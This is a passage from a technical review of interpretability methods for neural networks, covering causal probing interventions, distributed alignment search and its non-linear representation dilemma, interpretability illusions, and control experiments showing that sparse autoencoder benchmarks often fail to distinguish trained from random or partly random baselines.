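*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared six intervention methods on BERT, with grammatical number as the target property. It scored each method on how completely it changed the target property and how little it changed another property. Methods that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than those that replace its value, for example by turning singular into plural. Non-linear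 methods did better in early and middle layers, and linear methods did better in later ones. The scores were themselves measured with probes, so they are open to the usual doubts about probing, although linear and multilayer probes gave similar results.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the computation instead of directions. They used a cross-layer transcoder to trace which latents in Gemma-2-2B contribute to a toxicity probe's score and which contribute to the next token. Switching off the latents that matter only to the probe reduced its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Switching off those that matter only to the token changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's latents changed the token in 25% of cases. They checked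 only the most likely next token, so a toxicity signal that affects only later words would look unused.

### Copying a value from another input

An interchange intervention replaces a property's value with the value from a different input. This tests a more specific claim than removing the property does, because the researcher has to predict the new output.

The standard example is the hierarchical-equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes L, which is 1 if the objects in the first pair are equal and 0 otherwise, and R, which is defined the same way for the second pair. It answers "yes" if L = R.

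For the base input (3, 3, 1, 2), L = 1 and R = 0, so the answer is "no". For a source input that starts with (5, 4), L = 0. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set L to its value from the source, both L and R are 0 and the answer becomes "yes". If a network works the same way, some part of its activation should hold L, and copying that part from the source run to the base run should also change the answer from "no" to "yes".

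Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network in which this part is easy to find. Its first layer contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the same pair for x₃ and x₄. The first two neurons are both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they encode L. The four neurons have the values (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base input above. Copying the first two values from the source input gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which correctly describes two unequal pairs.

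Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a variable that may be spread over many neurons:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Translate the activation h into z = φ(h), where φ is an invertible function called the alignment map. In the original method φ is a rotation. Some coordinates of z belong to L, some to R, and the rest to everything the algorithm leaves out.
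3. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the base's L coordinates with the source's, translate back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust φ by gradient descent until they agree. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs of inputs, measure how often the two agree. This is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

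Geiger and colleagues report that no set of individual neurons in the network trained on the equality task matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the network's activations revealed a match. The original paper found perfect alignments both for equality and for a task about whether one word's meaning entails another's. In the entailment task, however, the supposed variable could be broken down into the identities of the words, so the high score did not show that the network stored the entailment relation itself.

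Step 1 leaves further room for fitting. For example, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separate rotations for different numbers of coordinates and keeps the best. But as with probes, the most important choice is the family of functions to which φ belongs.

### Any algorithm, any network

The two-bit copying network, which outputs a, shows what an unrestricted map can do. One roundabout algorithm for the same task computes v = a XOR b and then outputs v XOR b, which always equals a. An alignment map can send (a, b) to (a XOR b, b), with the first coordinate treated as v.

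If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), the map sends the base to (1, 1). The source has v = 0, so the swap gives (0, 1), which translates back to (1, 1). The network then outputs 1, as does the algorithm with v = 0 and b = 1. The same reasoning works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the map computes the XOR in both directions and the network never computes it or uses b.

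No linear map can do this. With (0, 0) as the base, the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each raise the output above ½, and the source (1, 1) must not. But under a linear map, the effect of (1, 1) is the sum of the other two effects, so it would also raise the output above ½.

The copying network is no special case. Sutter and colleagues need only five assumptions for their 2025 theorem that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network:

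- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each variable of the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map roughly as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so the activation identifies the input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map writes these values into the coordinates reserved for them. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that belongs to no real input, and whoever constructs the map can choose which activation that combination translates back into. They choose one from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption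 guarantees that such an activation exists. The fifth assumption is needed because a swap changes nothing when base and source are the same input, so the network's ordinary answer has to be right.

The second assumption matters most. If a layer had already merged inputs that the algorithm treats differently, no map could separate them again. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues makes this assumption hard to reject for decoder-only transformers. The third assumption can fail in theory when a model's vocabulary is much larger than its activation vector, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

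The theorem goes further than *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which showed that more than one algorithm can fit the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every intervention, this does not necessarily establish where in the network each variable is.

### High scores on random networks

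Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solves the equality task almost perfectly. With a non-linear map made of ten invertible layers, alignment was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it became much worse in the third layer. From the linear result alone, one could easily draw a conclusion about the network, perhaps that it has combined L and R by then. On a version of the network with random weights, the most expressive map still reached over 80%, on a task with only two possible answers.

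The other task was indirect-object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm picks the name using a single variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before.

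They also followed the largest model through training, where it began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight non-linear layers aligned it almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment later. The alignment of linear maps rose roughly as the model's task performance did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

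The theorem does not cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. They can still score 100% on the swap tests because the map has learned the task and can turn a swapped activation into one that produces the right name. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting φ to linear functions risks missing structure such as the onion codes in recurrent networks, but lifting the restriction makes success uninformative. They point out that the debate about probe complexity had the same form and never produced an agreed solution. Results with linear φ track the model's ability more closely, so they look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally.

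### Do the maps generalise?

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. But the maps they trained did work on held-out test data, so the overfitting in the proof isn't a good reason to dismiss the theorem as a curiosity.

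Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, so the 100% scores seem to depend on having learned something about particular names. As with Hewitt and Liang's probes, new sentences made from familiar words are too easy a test.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. On their view, a network does implement an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, because the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a good explanation should also help researchers predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either.

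Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that some alignments help. Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, for instance when a price comparison switched to another currency. Geiger and colleagues also stress that Sutter and colleagues found the maps hard to learn, even with multi-layer invertible networks. On the equality task, this was true of only one of the three algorithms tested. It merely copies the first object, and it stayed at around 50%. Learning succeeded at every layer for the other two.

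It is sensible to require that a map generalise, and the experiment with new names shows that this requirement can expose a bad map. The dilemma remains, because researchers still have to decide how different the new inputs should be. A map could work on new names but fail on new sentence patterns, and it would be unclear whether the map was bad or the network handles those patterns differently.

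### Linear maps can manufacture effects too

Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear maps, but linear maps have a problem of their own. Suppose a variable occupies one coordinate. Swapping it under a linear map changes the base activation h_b to

h_b + (u · (h_s − h_b)) w

where h_s is the source activation. The map reads the variable along u and writes it along w, with u · w = 1. A rotation forces u and w to be the same direction. Other linear maps allow them to differ, so the map can read one thing and write another.

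Even a causal test limited to rotations can mislead. Suppose every activation is (x, 0), where x is 1 or −1 and encodes some property, and the output depends only on the sign of the second number, so the network ignores the property. Swapping along the diagonal, u = w = (1, 1)/√2, from a source with x = 1 to a base with x = −1 changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes as if the network used x. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The swap combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction that affects the output but is normally inactive. They do not reject subspace interventions for this reason, but they ask for additional evidence that the subspace is the one the network uses.

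Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also catches good explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. We can see the first point by changing the example so that activations are (x, x). The diagonal is now the natural direction for the property, and swapping along it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is the source's activation. But the output still ignores half of that direction, so an ignored component is not enough to show that an explanation is illusory. It seems more useful to check whether the part that affects the output varies on ordinary inputs. In the original example that part never varied, and the swap created an activation that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal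 interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies such activations and separates harmless cases from pernicious ones.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the direction that affects the output need not be dormant. They invented a rule that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". No competent language model should follow this rule, but Pythia-1B encodes gender and has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A map that reads gender and writes to that direction makes the model appear to follow the rule. They prove that an invertible linear map can always link two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

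A small example shows why it matters whether an intervention can read along one direction, u, and write along another, w. Let the first number in an activation encode gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and the second the verb (plural if positive). All subjects are singular, so a sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −1) and one about a woman has (1, −1). Replacing the man's component along the diagonal with the woman's gives (0, 0), which is on the border between singular and plural. Reading along u = (1, 0) and writing along w = (1, 3) instead gives (1, 5), which is clearly plural. In the experiments, rotations had some effect on the verb, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates had a much stronger and more consistent effect.

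### Controls for causal methods

The invented grammar rule works much like a control task, because any success at it measures what the alignment map can produce on its own. As Sutter and colleagues note, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods in *CausalGym* (2024). Both that paper and the original DAS work sometimes found above-chance results on random networks, so a score needs this baseline even when the map is linear.

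As with probes, a tool that fails such a control may still have found something genuine. Cases are harder to judge when the proposed variable is plausible. One benchmark includes the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums, but rotations could not align it with the carry variable, while the slightly more expressive map of Sutter, Yao and colleagues could.

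To find out whether the variable was real, they moved activations to every point of the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the same test gives sensible results. Singular sentences lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences lie in the region that produces plural ones. For the carry, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. All the real sums lay in a region where moving them made no difference. They could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry would not do.

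Finally, they deleted the plane. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13). The plane could control the answer, but the model was almost as accurate without it. This is strong evidence against the carry variable being in that plane, though not quite proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The conclusion also depends on the claim that the two directions are causally independent in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for causal independence but no full definition.

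## Control experiments for sparse autoencoders

Hewitt and Liang tested probes by giving them random labels. SAEs don't use labels, so researchers have to randomise something else, such as the network, part of the SAE, the input text or the choice of latents. If an SAE scores just as well with the random version, the score is no evidence that the original mattered.

### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

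- the trained model
- a re-randomised model, with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian distribution that has the trained matrix's mean and variance
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained token embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input
- the "step-0" model, with the weights Pythia had before training began
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs

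The latents were scored with a procedure called fuzzing. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then gets other passages with some tokens highlighted. In some of these the latent is active on the highlighted tokens and in others it isn't, and the model has to tell them apart using only the description. The score is an AUROC, so chance is 0.5.

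The trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B had overlapping scores across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. SAE reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with model size.

A high average fuzzing score therefore doesn't show that the latents reflect anything the network learned. Latents from a random network probably score well because single words are easy to describe. Even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent that detects the word "river", which "active on the word river" describes very well. The noise control destroys this consistency, and the scores collapse as a result.

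Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They calculated each token's share of the total activity in the passages where a latent is most active, then computed the entropy of those shares. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower, and latents in later layers were no less tied to particular tokens. Entropy alone does not measure quality, since it was also high in the noise control, where the latents followed no pattern. The promising latents have both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, because a description captures their activity even though they respond to many tokens.

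A random network may have sparse structure for an SAE to find because it passes on structure from its input. If the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse z written along different directions. Random layers may also create sparse structure themselves. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer MLP were fairly easy to reconstruct from a few latents even when its inputs were Gaussian noise, and ordinary word vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such an MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network's architecture matters more.

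They also discuss two contrary results. In one-layer transformers, automated interpretability scores did separate trained from random networks. Many latents from the random network responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. This is consistent with the pattern in the smaller Pythia models.

The other result comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, in which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on networks that had learned from transcripts of chess and Othello games, then scored the SAEs on known properties of the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. On chess, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from language models to the data. Meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare,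 so structure that is merely sparse also tends to be meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The choice of score may matter just as much. A latent that detects a single move gets a perfect fuzzing score, but it provides little information about where the pieces stand, because that depends on many moves. The board-game score measures how well latents capture the positions of the pieces. A network has to compute these positions from its input, and a random network is unlikely to have done so.

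Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also note that a latent that detects a word may accurately describe a random network, since the network passes information about the word through its layers. Such a latent belongs to the network in the sense that it can be decoded there, but training did not produce it.

### Partly random autoencoders

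Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and repeated the experiment on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B. They compared each ordinary SAE with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the direction each latent writes along is random and never changes.
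- Frozen encoder: the direction each latent reads along is random and never changes. Training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the writing directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Besides reconstruction, they used three common tests. In the interpretability test, one copy of GPT-4o-mini describes a latent and another predicts from the description which of 100 passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark, which copies the values of some latents from one entity to another. A successful edit, for example, makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score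 averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving the others alone.

In the paper's main comparison, the frozen baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The three baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on layer 12, with about 160 latents active at a time.

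| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Many of the frozen baselines' results are close to those of the fully trained SAE, but overall they are not equal. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all layers and models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen baseline. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

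The editing scores are close partly because of how they are calculated. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, the average of complete failure at changing the target and complete success at leaving the rest alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. We can therefore learn very little about either kind of SAE from the near-ties on that model and on Gemma's later layer, where every score lies between 0.48 and 0.54.

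All three baselines can also learn a lot. With a frozen decoder, training can still adjust the whole encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so a frozen decoder is a weak control for them. The best version of this baseline also drew its random decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions reflected some of the data's structure.

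The soft-frozen decoder still lets a latent move partway toward a feature. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But a latent can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's and stay within the limit, which raises its cosine with the feature to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues therefore rule out only close alignment when they calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies beyond the reach of every latent. They infer from this calculation that the baseline's success can't come from learning meaningful directions, but partial alignment remains possible. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but a latent could still reach a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature.

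Of the three controls, the frozen encoder is the strictest test of when latents are active. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. It still reached 0.638 on probing, partly because probing uses the best of 73,728 random latents for each concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran two cleaner controls on an existing SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One shuffles the writing directions among the latents, so each latent is active exactly when it was before but writes along another latent's direction. The other randomizes the whole SAE and adjusts the threshold to keep the same number of latents active. The second probing column uses a larger collection of 113 datasets.

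| SAE | Probing | Probing, 113 datasets | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions doesn't change the probing or interpretability scores, which confirms that these scores don't depend on half of the SAE. But it ruins causal editing, as does randomising everything. The partly trained baselines scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on editing in the same layer, so much of their success probably came from the parts that training could still change.

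These controls are better evidence about the scores than about the latents. If an SAE with random writing directions scores 0.69 on probing, an ordinary SAE's score of 0.72 doesn't establish that its writing directions are right. Those directions may still be right, just as a probe with low selectivity may not have memorised its task. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

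An ordinary SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This one observation suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require learned directions, but it doesn't show what the remaining 95% of training contributed.

### When the true features are known

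A more direct test of the latents uses artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. In the easy setting, every feature was equally common. In the hard setting, the most common feature could appear in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 0.0003%. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so it had the right size and sparsity.

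The control experiments covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the 20 most active latents for every input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a latent counts as active, and Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

In the easy setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained roughly 70% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the hard setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations adds little to an SAE's loss, which would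 concern researchers looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

The test shows that good reconstruction does not imply recovery, but it is less clear how far the recovery rates carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated, but theirs is harder in one respect, the interference between active features. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 19 other active features disturb a simple linear reading of a feature of size 1 by about 0.1 × √19, or 0.44. With 160 random directions active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the disturbance would be about 0.26. TopK's advantage held on a more structured artificial benchmark but did not fully carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

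Chanin used that structured benchmark to test the scores themselves. It has 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. He trained 35 SAEs on it and added a perfect one, built directly from the true features. A useful score should rank SAEs roughly by how well their latents match those features.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on most tasks involving features the SAEs had the capacity to learn. But it stopped distinguishing between SAEs as scores approached the maximum. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

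Two other scores in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, did much worse:

- Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased probe, for instance on data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions are unharmed. At its standard setting it had no correlation with how well the latents matched the true features.

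On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Yet both were about zero on the shuffled and fully random SAEs, as a good score should be. A score that distinguishes random SAEs from trained ones can therefore still be useless for comparing trained ones.

The evaluation is also noisy. Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single comparison to be meaningful. For one-latent probing, the threshold was 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen-decoder experiment. That gap was not statistically significant even though the experiment averaged over three training runs. We can't tell from it whether the frozen baseline matched the ordinary SAE or the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect the difference.

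The audit also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation between runs, and four of these measured reconstruction. Of the other three, the probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable. These comparisons used one language model, and nobody can check the scores against the true features of a real language model.

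### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Those 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether latents make better probe inputs than raw activations. Latents can't add information to an activation, but the hope was that they would make the information already there easier to extract. If the latents correspond to concepts, a probe that chooses among only a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead.

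For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, including logistic regression and a multilayer probe. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they simulated a researcher who picks the best method on validation data and then measures it on test data. They compared the results of a researcher who could use SAE probes with those of one who couldn't.

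With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With little data or very unequal classes, where SAE probes should have had the best chance of helping, the researcher chose them for up to 40 datasets, again with no average gain. The validation set is a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe gave no benefit with wrong labels, and it often did worse on shifted test data, such as text in another language.

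One of these failures shows how a probe can come to rely on correlates of its target. The probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in a different language. It relied on eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the test sentences by 0.024.

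Other studies have reported that SAE-based classifiers outperform ordinary probes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the positive results on Gemma models came from comparing SAEs with probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both ordinary probes and SAE probes combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes' advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement.

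These results are disappointing for SAEs as a practical tool, but they are only indirect evidence about whether latents belong to the network. People chose the labels in the 113 datasets, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, so a latent could match one of the network's own variables perfectly and still not help predict any of them.

### "Reasoning" latents and trigger words

Researchers sometimes give a real latent the wrong name. Several studies looked for reasoning latents in language models by picking out those that were more active on text in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to the reasoning or to the words.

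Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty itself favours features for words over features for reasoning. Suppose the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and the penalty is α times the sum of the amounts. The best code then sets any amount below α/2 to zero and subtracts α/2 from the rest. Suppose also that a worked solution contributes an amount of 1 along one direction for the word "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions for the content of the reasoning, which varies between solutions. The two parts have equal energy, since 1² = 100 × 0.1². With α = 0.4, the code keeps 0.8 for "wait" and nothing for the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for random variation spread over many directions. They offer it as motivation, since nobody knows whether reasoning is spread out like this.

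The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly from the Gemma 3 family. For each, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from web text. They found the tokens and short phrases on which each latent was most active, inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning, and measured the change in activity. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. That range is generous because it includes small effects and counts each latent by the most successful of several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

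The remaining latents did not respond to isolated tokens, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro propose explanations for 248 of them and write two kinds of text as possible counterexamples. The first kind contained the suspected pattern without any reasoning, and counted if the latent reached half of its maximum activity. The second paraphrased genuine reasoning in a different style, and counted if activity fell below 5% of the maximum. The search found counterexamples of both kinds, and none of the latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

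A search of up to ten rounds will find exceptions to almost any imperfect detector, so it would help to know how many latents for simpler concepts pass the same test. The paraphrases are more convincing than this concern suggests, because a latent that tracked reasoning should not become almost inactive when only the style changes.

The researchers also ran a small steering experiment, adding the directions of three top-ranked latents to the activations of Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper describes the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing, and the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the latents have anything to do with reasoning.

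The study refutes the label "reasoning", but a latent that detects "Let's break down" may still correspond to something the network represents and uses. The results also don't rule out that the network represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that such a representation could be spread over many latents or take a non-linear form.

### Do selection scores predict effects?

Researchers usually choose latents because their activity correlates with some behaviour, then try to change that behaviour by editing them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether the correlation reliably predicts the effect of editing.

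Observed activations and outputs don't, in general, determine the effect of editing the activations. Suppose every activation has the form (x, x) and the output is the second number. A probe that reads the first number predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change. More data of the same kind would never expose the mistake, because a network that outputs the first number would produce identical activations and outputs. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

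The solution is to use the network itself. Its gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over prompts predicts the edit's effect accurately as long as the edit is small. Guo and colleagues call this prediction the attribution. They compared it with the predictions of linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition.

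For latents selected by a statistical importance test, the attribution was typically only 3% to 5% of the effect a probe implied. Small edits along directions chosen for their large probe coefficients had real effects that matched the attribution almost exactly and were less than 1% of what the probes implied. This match is unsurprising because the attribution is based on the gradient, which is defined by the effect of very small changes.

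Switching off a latent completely is a better test because the edit isn't small. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and the probe 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because many of its predictions were exactly zero, which counted as wrong. These zeros occurred because the probe read only the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones. At five times a latent's maximum activity, the gradient was no longer a good predictor either.

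The choice of score also affects which latents researchers would pick. In 28 comparisons, each for one model and task, the attribution picked out the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance test 3 times, and the size of the probe's coefficient once. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the latent ranked first by the importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

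Editing any latent may change the output somewhat, so even a large effect needs a baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) therefore also edits randomly chosen latents for comparison. The network is a small MLP that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings inferred from option prices. Five groups of concepts appeared consistently in SAEs trained from different seeds, including the current price, interest rates and moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current one). Editing the moneyness latents had about 4.5 times the effect of editing random ones. The other four groups had no more effect than random latents when edited alone, although one of them, a measure of how volatility had recently varied across options, mattered in combination with moneyness. Probes could still recover the current price and three measures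 of past volatility from the SAE's latents, explaining 27% to 49% of their variance. Without the random baseline, the usual tests would have led to the conclusion that the network uses all five groups.

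## Whether different sparse autoencoders find the same features

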